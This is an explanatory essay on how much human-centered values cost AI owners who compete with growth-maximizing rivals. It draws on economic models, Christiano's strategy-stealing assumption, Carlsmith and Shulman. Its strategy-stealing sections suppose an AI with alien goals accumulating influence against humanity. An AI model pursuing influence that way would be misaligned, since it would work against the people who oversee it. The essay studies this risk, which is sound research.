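# What human-centered values cost AI owners who compete with pure growth maximizers

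## What does it mean to call human-centered values a competitive tax?

A values tax is the growth or wealth that the owner of an AI system gives up because of what that owner values, when the AI is as capable and obedient as a rival's. The idea belongs to AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. It concerns a future economy in which AI does most of the work, including designing products, running factories, negotiating contracts and carrying out research. Every AI does what its owner wants, and the owners, who may be people, firms or states, compete for land, energy, computing power and political influence.

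A human-centered AI owner gives up some gains for the sake of people or nature. It might turn down a profitable fraud or leave a forest standing. A growth maximizer uses every resource and every available method to gain more resources. If both have equally good AI, does the human-centered owner fall behind, and if so, how far?

Human ownership of AI may not protect most people, because the profits would go to particular people rather than to humans as a group, and could accumulate with those who share the least. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the computer scientist David Duvenaud, asked why it isn't enough for humans to own and operate all the AIs, since the profits would then flow back to humans and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud agreed that such protections are worth trying to set up. But even if AI stays obedient, the conflict among people remains. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism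 Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between humanity and an AI population with preferences of its own, and notes that if AI stays a tool without goals, the other party is the people who control it.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined human minds running as software. Some, which he called "eudaemonic agents", keep up art, friendship and play. Others hand over every mental function that a specialist module performs better, or never stop working. The eudaemonic agents are less efficient, so they lose out. They might run out of resources and die off, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom regarded even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the winners would use resources that could have served better purposes. *Superintelligence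 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues similarly that, with AI, anyone who does not put power first is likely to lose influence to those who do, and that this may end in catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument on the other side comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano imagines that an AI with goals alien to ours controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. We could reasonably hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving things that humans like if the strategy-stealing assumption holds. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. The name comes from the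 mathematics of games, where a standard proof has one player "steal", or copy, the other's supposed winning strategy.

Humans have to capture flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can decide how to use later, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The simplest case is money, where an AI working for humans can make exactly the same investments as its rival and pay the proceeds into a different account.

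The 99% figure rests on a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor, who proved a small theorem about it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017). In her model, each player chooses an action, and these actions determine the players' shares of a fixed total. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor shows that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one, and knows how everyone else will play, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k.

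In the proof, the majority divides itself into k − 1 groups, each as large as the rival coalition, and any leftover players do as they please. Each group picks its moves at random, with the same probabilities as the rival. The groups are then identical to the rival except in name, so each expects the same share. Since the rival is one of k equals, it can expect at most 1/k of the pie. If k is 100, the majority gets its 99%.

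The theorem gives the majority only its proportional share, and the majority has to know the rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Taylor points out that in the real world the right move depends on a party's situation, so the majority has to copy the rival's way of turning its situation into resources, and it isn't clear how to infer that from the rival's behavior. The theorem also doesn't help a minority. Human-centered owners with 30% of the world's wealth cannot split into groups the size of a rival with 70%, and Taylor constructs symmetric games in which any majority can take almost everything.

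Values affect the step of the argument in which each group plays exactly as its rival does, because an owner who refuses to lie cannot copy a strategy that calls for lying. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after the shares are handed out. An owner who wins the same share as its rival and then spends part of it on people's welfare has less left for the next round.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and the last, "other preferences", is the one about an owner's values. People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. If the AI puts everything it has into gaining influence while humans put in a tenth of what they have, Christiano would not be very surprised to see the AI end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. (If the AI starts with 1 unit and humans with 99, its 1 unit competes with 9.9, and 1 out of 10.9 is about 9%.) The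 arithmetic is the same if the rival is a human owner who wants only to expand and everyone has equally obedient systems.

Christiano does not think this is a reason to abandon the assumption. He suggests that the simplest approach is to count only the part of people's preferences that is about the long term. People who care less about the long term then have less influence over it, which gives their rival a "one-time advantage". A majority might recover some of that advantage, for example by taxing savers. He admits that this is messier when people have scruples about how they acquire resources, since a competitor without those scruples could get ahead. Overall, he concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to act on. He expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he says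 he isn't confident of this and has no measurements to support it.

In the comments, Wei Dai called Christiano's treatment of long-term preferences "too glib". Dai argued that if people would, on reflection, wish they had given the long term more weight, even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value, and he was not sure the loss would be one-time. Christiano replied that he did worry about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future. Dai also objected to the word "assumption", which makes the claim sound like a settled premise when it is closer to a condition that someone would have to bring about. Christiano said he meant something one supposes for the sake of a particular argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal of making it true.

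### Costs of control and costs of values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the question again in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, "Can goodness compete?". He begins by separating the labor, the values that direct the labor, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. In most jobs today the three are closely linked, because people work out of concern for their own welfare. AI could separate them. Carlsmith says flatly that biological humans will not be able to compete as workers once technology is advanced enough. But human values could still compete, because highly competitive AIs could do the earning and the fighting and bring the proceeds back to people, who would spend them on whatever they care about. He finds this picture strange and suspects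 that values and abilities are not so cleanly separated in real minds. But it lets him ask how much people's values put them at a competitive disadvantage when the quality of the labor is equal.

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI do what its owner wants at all. It might include additional training and testing, or the loss from settling for a weaker system that developers can control. It may well be higher for owners with humane aims, since goodness is harder to measure than clicks. Even if engineers eliminated this cost, an owner who told a perfectly obedient AI never to steal would forgo whatever theft would have brought in. That loss is the values tax. Carlsmith describes both costs as forms of alignment tax but insists that the difference between them matters. Research on controlling AI can reduce the first cost but not the second.

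Carlsmith also thinks that people confuse two kinds of bad competition. One kind is like an arms race, in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on other things, but each builds because the other does. A binding agreement would leave both better off, so both have a reason to seek one, even if it is hard to reach. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind, partly because better technology may make commitments easier to trust.

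He is less optimistic about a rival that wants growth for its own sake. He imagines a race to settle the universe in which a competitor can burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy about 1% sooner. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips (a stock example in AI safety of a powerful system with a worthless goal) would agree to ban this, because a burnt galaxy yields no paperclips. A party that cares only about expanding has no reason to agree, because there is nothing it would rather do with the galaxy.

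In the talk, Carlsmith called such parties "locusts". He regretted the word while answering questions, because it makes them sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. A growth maximizer is a person, firm or state of this kind with obedient AI, and it is an extreme case. An audience member said that no full locusts exist today and that half-locusts would come first. Carlsmith answered that the same reasoning applies by degree wherever there is pressure to value power more. When another audience member questioned his choice of rival, he conceded that picking the most difficult opponent out of all possible value systems is a bit of a cheat.

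A values tax is a difference between two owners, so its size depends on the rival. If both refuse to steal, that refusal puts neither at a disadvantage. The tax is largest against a pure growth maximizer, which refuses nothing. It should usually be smaller against the rivals that human-centered owners are likely to meet.

### What the word "tax" gets right and wrong

Most of the human-centered values in question are ordinary. Obeying the law and respecting property means paying for things an owner could have taken. Sparing ecosystems leaves land, water and minerals unused. People whose rights an owner respects can refuse what the owner wants. An owner who accepts only plans that humans can understand will sometimes reject a better one, and an owner who needs human approval for decisions has to wait for it while a rival's AI keeps acting.

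"Tax" suits these costs because each reduces what an owner could have gained but leaves the owner's abilities otherwise intact. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that some values cost something, but they disagree about whether the tax rate is closer to 0.1 percent or 50 percent, and whether it compounds. A tax that all competitors pay puts none of them behind, which is why common rules might help. Bostrom even proposed a literal tax on the other side, with governments taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing the minds that keep them.

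Human-centered values differ from a tax in two ways. First, the owner often gets what it wanted for the money. An owner who wants income in order to improve people's welfare, and spends a tenth of it on that, loses only ground against its rival. Second, a tax rate suggests a steady, predictable deduction, but refusing to use certain means may make no difference for years and then lose the owner a war.

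The word "tax" also presumes that these values put an owner at a disadvantage, but some may help as much as they hinder. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that affection, fairness and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition because a group whose members cooperate beats individuals who fight one another. The argument assumes that the parties have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, a memory of past dealings and a way to communicate. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. People follow a rule like "do not steal" partly because they can't work out, case by case, when theft would go unpunished. Millidge granted that advanced AIs might manage this calculation, and that some parties might become too powerful for coalitions to check. Human cooperation is therefore good evidence that decency can be an advantage,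 but weaker evidence that it will remain one among owners with very capable AI.

A questioner at Carlsmith's talk raised the related hope that markets reward whoever serves people's preferences. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the wealth behind them. If human-centered owners and the people they support hold a shrinking share of wealth, the market's reward for serving them shrinks too.

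A growth maximizer, by definition, uses every available method, so it will also be honest and generous wherever that helps it grow on balance. A decent practice that helps growth is therefore not part of the tax, but it gives a human-centered owner no lead over such a rival. To come out ahead because of its values, the human-centered owner needs a benefit that the rival cannot copy. The most likely one is other people's trust, if they can tell an owner who would keep a promise at a loss from one who keeps promises only when it gains by doing so.

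## Does the cost compound or stay a one-time handicap?

An owner who gives up 5% of something for its values could end up 5% poorer than its rival, or with almost nothing by comparison. The outcome depends on what the 5% is a fraction of and how often the owner gives it up.

A simple way to keep score is the wealth ratio R, which is the wealth of human-centered owners divided by the wealth of growth maximizers. If human-centered owners hold 99% of the world's wealth, R is 99. When the two groups' wealth grows at steady rates g_h and g_m, the ratio after t years is

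R(t) = R(0) · exp((g_h − g_m)t)

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the two rates are equal, the ratio stays where it is, however fast both groups grow. If g_h is even slightly lower, the ratio keeps falling toward zero. A loss that lowers the ratio once and then leaves it constant is a level effect. A loss that lowers g_h is a growth-rate effect, and it does more damage the longer growth continues.

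### Lump sums, fixed bills and a share of returns

Suppose human-centered owners give away a tenth of their wealth once and then invest exactly as their rivals do. R, the ratio of their wealth to their rivals', falls from 99 to 89.1 and stays there. Their share of the world's wealth falls from 99% to 98.9%.

A fixed yearly bill looks worse but comes to much the same thing. An owner with wealth W0 who earns a return r and pays k a year has, after t years,

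W(t) = (W0 − k/r) · exp(rt) + k/r

The k/r at the end soon becomes negligible next to the rest. What remains is the fortune of an owner who paid a single levy of k/r at the start and nothing afterwards. (Equivalently, the owner could set aside an endowment of k/r and let the interest cover the bill forever.)

This levy shrinks as the return rises. Suppose owners have $400 trillion, roughly the world's stock of productive physical capital according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). They promise $5,000 a year to each of eight billion people, or $40 trillion a year. At a 5% return they can't afford it, since they earn only $20 trillion a year. But Forethought estimates that physical capital might double about once a year after AI can do all human work. At that pace r is about 0.69, and the permanent commitment costs as much as a one-time levy of $58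 trillion, about 14% of what they have.

This only works if the bill stays fixed. If the bill grows at rate b, because people expect their living standard to rise with the economy, the equivalent levy is k/(r − b), which grows without limit as b approaches r. An owner whose bill grows as fast as its investments eventually runs out of money, however small the bill was at first.

A cost that takes a constant fraction of returns never bankrupts the owner, but it does compound. Let a human-centered owner lose a fraction τ of the returns its rival earns, year after year, perhaps because it turns down profitable deals or spends part of its income on people's welfare. Then g_h = (1 − τ)g_m, and

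R(t) = R(0) · exp(−τN)

Here N is the rival's total growth in e-foldings. One e-folding is growth by a factor of e, or a bit under one and a half doublings. The formula doesn't depend on the number of years or on whether growth was steady or came in bursts.

The Sun's total output would limit N to about 31 e-foldings, since humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power and the Sun puts out about 380 trillion terawatts. A nearer limit is the sunlight that reaches the ground. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Energy use could therefore grow by at least 8.5 e-foldings on Earth alone. If wealth grows in step with energy use, human-centered owners who start with 99% end up with the following shares.

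| Fraction of returns given up (τ) | Share after 8.5 e-foldings | Share after 31 e-foldings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 98% | 95% |
| 15% | 97% | about half |
| 30% | 89% | 1% |

As long as growth stays on Earth, even a 30% tax leaves owners with human-centered values holding most of the wealth. Over the longer run, a 30% tax cuts their share to about 1%, but a 5% tax still leaves them with most of the wealth. The 31 e-foldings used here are the rival's own growth. A rival that starts with 1% and ends up with nearly all the Sun's output has grown by about 35 e-foldings, which would lower the owners' final share in the last row from 1% to 0.3%. These results also assume that the owners start with 99% of the wealth, which is generous. If they start with half and pay a 5% tax, they end with about 18%.

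Thirty-one e-foldings are about 44 doublings. These would take 1,300 years at the recent pace of roughly one doubling every 30 years, or 44 years at one doubling a year. Human-centered owners lose the same share in both cases, but sooner if growth is faster.

### A fixed delay

Some kinds of care cause delay. A human-centered owner might wait three months before building its first fully automated factory, then do everything its rival does three months later. Under exponential growth at rate g, a delay of d years multiplies R by exp(−gd) and then has no further effect. A three-month delay lowers R by 0.6% if growth doubles wealth every 30 years, and by 16% if it doubles wealth every year. Repeated delays compound. An owner who falls another three months behind every year grows at three-quarters of its rival's speed, which is a values tax of 25% on returns.

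Growth may not stay exponential. Forethought considers output that follows the path Y(t) = Y0/(1 − aY0t), where Y0 is starting output and a is a constant. The growth rate rises with output, and output becomes infinite at a finite date T = 1/(aY0). An owner d years behind on the same path has a fraction (T − t)/(T − t + d) of the leader's output. An owner one year behind therefore has 91% of the leader's output ten years before T, 50% one year before and 8% one month before. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives this kind of growth from a model in which capital wears out but data does not. Even if each extra bit of data is worth less than the last, capital and data together make output unbounded in finite time.

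Real output can't become infinite, so the leader would eventually run into limits of technology or resources, and a latecomer could catch up. Forethought also finds two serious obstacles to outgrowing the world before then. Countries that trade grow together as a bloc, so a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the other 75% if they traded among themselves. Latecomers can also copy inventions instead of making them. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying. This is fairly good news for human-centered owners if they start as the majority and keep trading with one another.

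After that, expansion into space might be slower than exponential. If an owner settles space in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it holds grows with the cube of time. An owner who starts d years late then has ((t − d)/t)³ of the leader's volume, where t is the number of years since the leader started. A one-year delay leaves the latecomer with 3% less volume than the leader after a century and 0.3% less after a thousand years, and the gap keeps shrinking in percentage terms. Even an owner who always expands 1% more slowly has only about 3% less volume, and that percentage stays constant.

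The cubic calculation assumes that some space is still unclaimed when the latecomer arrives. If both start from the same planet and the leader claims whatever it reaches, the latecomer could get nothing even if it is only slightly behind. Forethought leaves open whether space resources would go to the first mover or be divided roughly in proportion to economic size. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed the rest during a brief lead could make that lead permanent.

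### Diminishing returns and machines that build machines

The formula for a tax on returns assumes that whoever reinvests more keeps growing faster, which generally isn't true in economies that depend on human labor. In Robert Solow's standard model of growth, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. Machines also wear out, so capital per worker stops rising once new investment only just replaces what wears out. A country that invests less reaches that point sooner, at a lower level of capital. If a country with a human-centered government invests a 10% smaller share of its output than a growth-maximizing neighbor does, and capital earns a third of all income, roughly as it does now, that country ends up with about 5% less output. From then on, both countries grow at the pace of technology, so the gap stays at about 5%,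 which economists call a level effect.

If machines do everything that people did, including building more machines, nothing becomes scarce as capital accumulates. Output is then proportional to capital, or Y = AK, where A is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. A country that invests a fraction s of its output, and whose capital wears out at rate δ, grows at the rate sA − δ for as long as this lasts. If it invests a 10% smaller share of its output than an otherwise identical neighbor, it grows more slowly every year, and its wealth keeps falling relative to its neighbor's.

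Whether AI moves the world from the Solow model to the AK model depends on how well machines can replace people. If production needs both capital and labor, long-run growth requires technology that makes workers more productive, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If capital can substitute for labor well enough, accumulation alone can sustain growth. Replacing people in most jobs may not be enough, because *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that as long as some essential tasks still need humans, those tasks hold back the whole economy and absorb more and more of its capital. Growth accelerates once human thinking is no longer essential to any task. A proportional values tax could therefore look fairly harmless for years while a few essential jobs still need people, then begin to compound when AI takes over the last of them.

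Land and other natural resources would still be scarce. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which AI replaces labor and a fixed resource such as land earns 5% of income. This brings back the Solow model, so investing less again has a level effect, meaning that the output ratio eventually stops falling. But the effect is much larger, because capital's share of income rises from 33% to 95%. In the Solow model, output settles at a level proportional to s raised to the power α/(1 − α), where s is the investment rate and α is capital's share. The power is one half when capital's share is one third, but 19 when it is 95%, so a country whose investment rate is 10% lower ends up with 86% less output.

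These comparisons are between separate economies, such as states that trade little. Owners who invest in the same market all earn the same return on the same assets, so diminishing returns slow everyone equally and don't help those who reinvest less. Today, big spenders keep a share of the wealth in such a market largely because they earn wages. Someone who spends all their investment income can still save from a salary, and their share need not fall to zero as long as salaries grow with the economy.

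AI that replaces labor would remove this support. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model automation breakaway, the point at which investors no longer need workers' savings either. Breakaway comes when income from physical capital and "artificial labour" yields enough savings to pay for further automation. (Artificial labour does a worker's job, but an owner can buy it and multiply it like a machine.) In their model, farsighted investors start relying less on workers' savings while those savings still bring a net benefit. People who live on wages might thus lose their income and their usefulness as investors at about the same time.

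### Patience, accuracy and survival in markets

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied a closely related contest among investors, asking whether markets shift wealth toward people with accurate beliefs. Their main result applies to complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event at every future date. In these markets, long-run survival depends only on the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and the trader's discount factor, which is the weight the trader gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. A patient trader has a discount factor close to one.

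*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives each trader a survival index, equal to the logarithm of its discount factor minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth. If total resources stay within fixed bounds, the consumption of every trader whose index is below the highest one goes to zero. How much traders dislike risk doesn't change this result.

In the simplest version, each trader spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each year and divides the rest among bets according to its beliefs. Suppose two traders have the same beliefs, but one keeps 96% of its wealth each year and the other keeps 95%. The less patient trader's wealth shrinks by about 1% a year relative to the other's, and after a century that ratio is down to 35% of its starting value. The cost of wrong beliefs compounds too. A trader who thinks a fair coin comes up heads 60% of the time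 loses about 2% per round relative to one who knows the coin is fair.

If all owners have equally good AI, their beliefs should be about equally accurate, so their long-run shares would depend on patience. An owner who spends slightly more each year on people alive today behaves like a trader with a slightly lower discount factor. By Blume and Easley's result, that owner's share goes to zero, however small the difference. This is probably the strongest theoretical case that even small costs from human-centered values compound.

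But the result can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that returns 2 for every 1 invested. One buyer knows this. The other believes the return is 3 and therefore saves more. The accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth in period t is 1/(1 + (3/2)^(t−1)), which starts at half and is below 3% by the tenth period. With more assets to trade, the accurate buyer could have bet against the other's mistake and won. The survey also reports an example with only money and one risky asset, in which a trader who is both patient and accurate disappears.

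Even complete markets don't guarantee the result. Blume and Easley show that in a growing economy, the outcome also depends on how willing traders are to put off spending until they are much richer. A trader with a lower index can take over if it is willing enough, though a growth maximizer is as willing as anyone could be. In *Survival in Speculative Markets*, Dindo (2017) uses a more flexible description of people's attitudes to risk and time, and finds that traders with different beliefs can coexist forever, or that the most accurate one can vanish. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) get permanent disagreement in a model where traders die and are replaced by newcomers who have to learn from scratch.

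These exceptions aren't especially reassuring for human-centered owners. In the one-asset example, the buyer who saves less still loses, and AI systems that manage fortunes need not die or forget what they have learned. But the exceptions do show that wealth can move toward the wrong people for reasons other than impatience, so a 1% difference in savings doesn't give a precise forecast.

### Is Christiano's advantage really one-time?

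In Christiano's example from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, humans put only a tenth of their resources into gaining influence, and the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%. This is a one-time advantage if humans spend nine-tenths of their wealth once and reinvest everything afterwards. If they instead keep reinvesting only a tenth of each year's returns, τ is 90%. The AI then catches up with humans after growing 165-fold, and after 31 e-foldings humans hold about one ten-billionth of the total.

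Christiano expects the milder outcome because people differ in how much they save. Suppose a tenth of human wealth belongs to people who reinvest all their returns, and the rest to people who spend all of theirs. Humans as a whole still save only a tenth of their returns. But the savers' wealth grows as fast as the AI's, while the spenders' wealth stays flat and soon becomes a negligible share of the total. R falls from 99 to 9.9 and stops there, so the loss is a one-time one. If everyone instead saved a tenth of their returns, the overall savings rate would be the same, but the loss would be catastrophic.

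Christiano described this view in an earlier post, *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argued that selection favors patience above all, so the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then. He expected their values to be mostly altruistic.

The philosophical weak point is the assumption that patient people will have human-centered values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replies that fanatics care about the far future too. He models a population in which people who share Christiano's values start at 1% and multiply at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% and multiply at 1.8, and people who think short-term multiply at 1. The share with Christiano's values rises to just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share grows throughout. Crawford admits that it is implausible for one fanatical group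 to stay ahead permanently. Still, human-centered owners have to keep up with whoever grows fastest, not just be more patient than average.

The arithmetic supports both of Wei Dai's objections, that the loss might not be one-time and that even a one-time loss could be enormous. If humans put aside only a thousandth of their wealth instead of a tenth, the AI ends up with 91%, even without compounding. Dai also suggested that the claim may fail if people's values are inconsistent over time. Someone who always plans to start saving next year expects a one-time loss, but the loss is permanent. An AI that faithfully carries out this person's wishes will repeat the mistake. Christiano replied that he has in mind an AI that gathers resources and keeps its user in control of them, which is what people would want on reflection.

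That might solve the problem for owners who forget to save. It doesn't help an owner who saves everything but refuses to earn money in certain ways, because its investments still grow more slowly, however patient it is. Christiano grants that such strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

### Buying shares in the rival

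A less violent option is for owners who won't use certain methods to invest in firms that do. Say human-centered owners start with half of the world's wealth and their own businesses earn 30% less than a growth maximizer's. After 31 e-foldings they hold about 0.01% of the world's wealth. Suppose they instead put half their money into the growth maximizer's firms at the start, at a fair price, and leave it there. That half grows as fast as the rival's wealth, so R falls from 1 to 0.5 and no further, and they end up with a third of the world's wealth. The shares turn a growth-rate effect into a level effect because the owners' wealth no longer depends on their own methods.

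Owners don't need to know in advance which methods will win. Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2020), in *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, study a market in which investors compete for the payoffs of several assets. In the version without a bank account, the best rule is to invest a fraction of wealth in each asset equal to that asset's expected share of all payoffs. An investor who does this never falls below some positive share of total wealth, whatever the others do. The investors in this model reinvest everything, so the rule doesn't protect an owner who keeps spending its returns on people's welfare.

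Lending could work as well. Trammell and Korinek point out that the interest rate has to equal the return on capital when investors can move freely between lending and owning capital.

All of this depends on the growth maximizer's cooperation. It will sell shares or borrow only if it gains from it. After something like Edhan and Hellman's breakaway, it may be able to finance itself, so the time to buy shares would be early. Outside shareholders also need courts that can stop the firm from diluting their stake or never paying them, because a growth maximizer will do both if it can get away with it.

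If human-centered owners had 99% of the wealth and put most of it into the rival's firms, they would own nearly all the shares and would normally control the firms, which would make them responsible for the firms' methods. A smaller shareholder avoids that responsibility but still funds conduct it objects to. An owner that objects to profiting from theft, and not just to committing it, can't buy the shares at all.

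## Why do some values only use up resources while others rule out moves?

An owner who won't profit from theft has a different kind of value from one who spends part of their income on people's welfare, and the difference greatly affects how much the values cost.

An owner satisfies a consumption value by spending resources on things such as medicine or housing. A side constraint forbids certain means, whatever they would gain. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as part of his account of rights. Someone who wants as little theft as possible would steal once to prevent five thefts, but someone who treats the ban on theft as a side constraint would not, because the rule is about what they themselves may do.

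### Spending can wait

Suppose two owners each have 100, and invested money doubles every year. The human-centered owner wants to spend a fifth on people's welfare. If it spends 20 at once and invests the other 80, it has 2,560 after five years, while its rival, which invests everything, has 3,200. If it instead invests everything for five years and then gives away a fifth, it still keeps 2,560, but people receive 640 instead of 20. It also stays as rich as its rival until then, which matters if the two might fight or bid for the same land.

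Some spending can't wait, because people who are ill now may be dead in five years, and money spent later won't help them. But an owner can limit this spending to the most urgent needs, and as long as the total doesn't grow with the economy, it has the same effect as a one-time levy.

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, considered an extreme case of postponement. He imagined two civilizations that start settling space at the same time from neighboring stars. The Eudaimonians want to create many people with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly top speed and wait to create these lives until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

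Until then, the Eudaimonians' only handicap is the extra data their probes carry. Any self-replicating probe needs AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. An instruction to create worthwhile lives later, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add a billionth to this data. Data is a small part of what a probe carries, so Shulman guessed that the probe might travel about a trillionth slower. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more than this delay.

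Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so the race between probes ends before a difference as small as a trillionth adds up. If unclaimed resources extended forever in every direction, even that difference would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Shulman also expected the instruction to survive the journey, since computers can compare spare copies and correct errors.

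The Eudaimonians would even burn star systems for speed early on, if this left more resources for worthwhile lives in the end. They would stop as unclaimed space ran out. The Locusts would gain less and less from continuing, because fewer places would be left to reach first.

One reader commented that this plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another reader doubted that settlers could defend what they had captured without putting all their resources into weapons. This second objection seems more serious to me, because the Eudaimonians can't start devoting resources to welfare until they can safely stop competing.

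The second reader also asked whether the probes might be conscious and suffer during the journey. An owner who dislikes suffering would weigh theirs against the happy lives to come, and would probably still launch them. An owner who refuses to create any workers that suffer would need a different probe, and Shulman's figure of a trillionth doesn't include the resources that would take.

### The price of a forbidden move

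An owner can't postpone a side constraint, because it applies while the contest is under way. Its cost is the gap between the best option overall and the best permitted option. Suppose an owner with 100 can reach 110 this year by honest trade. If the most profitable fraud would bring it to 108, refusing to commit fraud costs nothing. If the fraud would bring it to 112, refusing costs 2. If similar chances come up every year, the loss compounds like a tax on returns.

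The loss from several constraints together can be larger than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose honest trade still brings the owner to 110, and either lying or stealing would bring it to 115. An owner who refuses only one of the two can do the other and lose nothing, but an owner who refuses both loses 5. Adding up the separate losses can therefore underestimate the total. It can also overestimate the total if two constraints rule out the same move.

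The cost has no upper limit when a forbidden move decides the contest. Suppose two owners are equally rich, so the wealth ratio R is 1, and each could seize part of the other's wealth by breaking into its accounts. The growth maximizer does this, but the human-centered owner won't, even in retaliation. The last column below gives the tax on returns that would lower R by as much as the theft does over 31 e-foldings, roughly the growth that the Sun's output allows.

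| Share of wealth seized | R afterwards | Equally damaging tax on returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 3.5% |
| 99% | 0.005 | 17% |
| 100% | 0 | no tax is large enough |

Stealing a tenth of an owner's wealth once does less harm in the long run than a 1% tax on its returns, but a rival that can take everything wins immediately.

The table assumes that the victim has no good permitted defense. An owner that won't break into other people's accounts can still protect its own, and if that works, it loses no more from its scruple than the resources it spends on protection. Some constraints also let an owner buy what it may not take. Respect for property rules out taking a field but not buying it, so the cost is the price of the field, unless the field's owner refuses to sell. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold even when keeping them would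 lead to catastrophe. An owner that would break its rules to avoid ruin has limited its possible loss, at least if it notices the danger in time.

This is why scruples are a harder problem for Christiano than spending. His remedy in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, counting only long-term preferences, doesn't help because a scruple doesn't make an owner care less about the long term. An owner with 99% of the world's wealth could devote all of it to the long term and still lose to an unscrupulous rival if winning requires a move the owner refuses to make.

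Carlsmith finds it unsurprising that the strategy-stealing assumption came from a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges actions by their results. People in this tradition pictured a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer. Both do the same things until the end, when one creates happy minds and the other makes paperclips. They were thinking about consumption values. Someone who believes certain means are wrong in themselves has less reason to expect good values to compete on equal terms.

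One reply is that rivals may have constraints too, though not necessarily admirable ones. A dictator might refuse out of vanity to let AI command the army, and lose battles as a result. This reply is less reassuring if there are many rivals, because the least constrained one may come out ahead.

### Norway's oil fund

The cost of a side constraint is hard to measure because nobody sees what the owner would have earned by breaking it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a partial exception. The fund invests the country's oil and gas income in thousands of companies abroad but excludes some on ethical grounds. Its manager, a unit of Norges Bank, the central bank, compares the fund's share index with the same index with the excluded companies added back.

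Product-based exclusions cover companies that produce things such as tobacco, coal and some kinds of weapons. Conduct-based exclusions cover companies that contribute to, for instance, human rights violations, severe environmental damage or gross corruption.

Product-based exclusions lowered the index's return by 0.10 percentage points a year from 2006 to 2017, and conduct-based exclusions raised it by 0.04, according to CIO's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund’s Returns*. The net loss was 0.06 points a year. At that rate, the fund would be about 6% poorer after a century than an identical fund without exclusions. If shares return 6% a year, this is a values tax of 1%.

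Estimates this small depend heavily on the period. A year earlier, the pensions magazine IPE had reported a cumulative loss of 1.1 percentage points since 2006, and by the end of 2017 the loss was 1.6 points. The gain from conduct-based exclusions isn't good evidence that ethical exclusions raise returns, either. IPE reported that it came mainly from excluding mining companies on environmental grounds, and a bad decade for mining shares would have produced the same gain.

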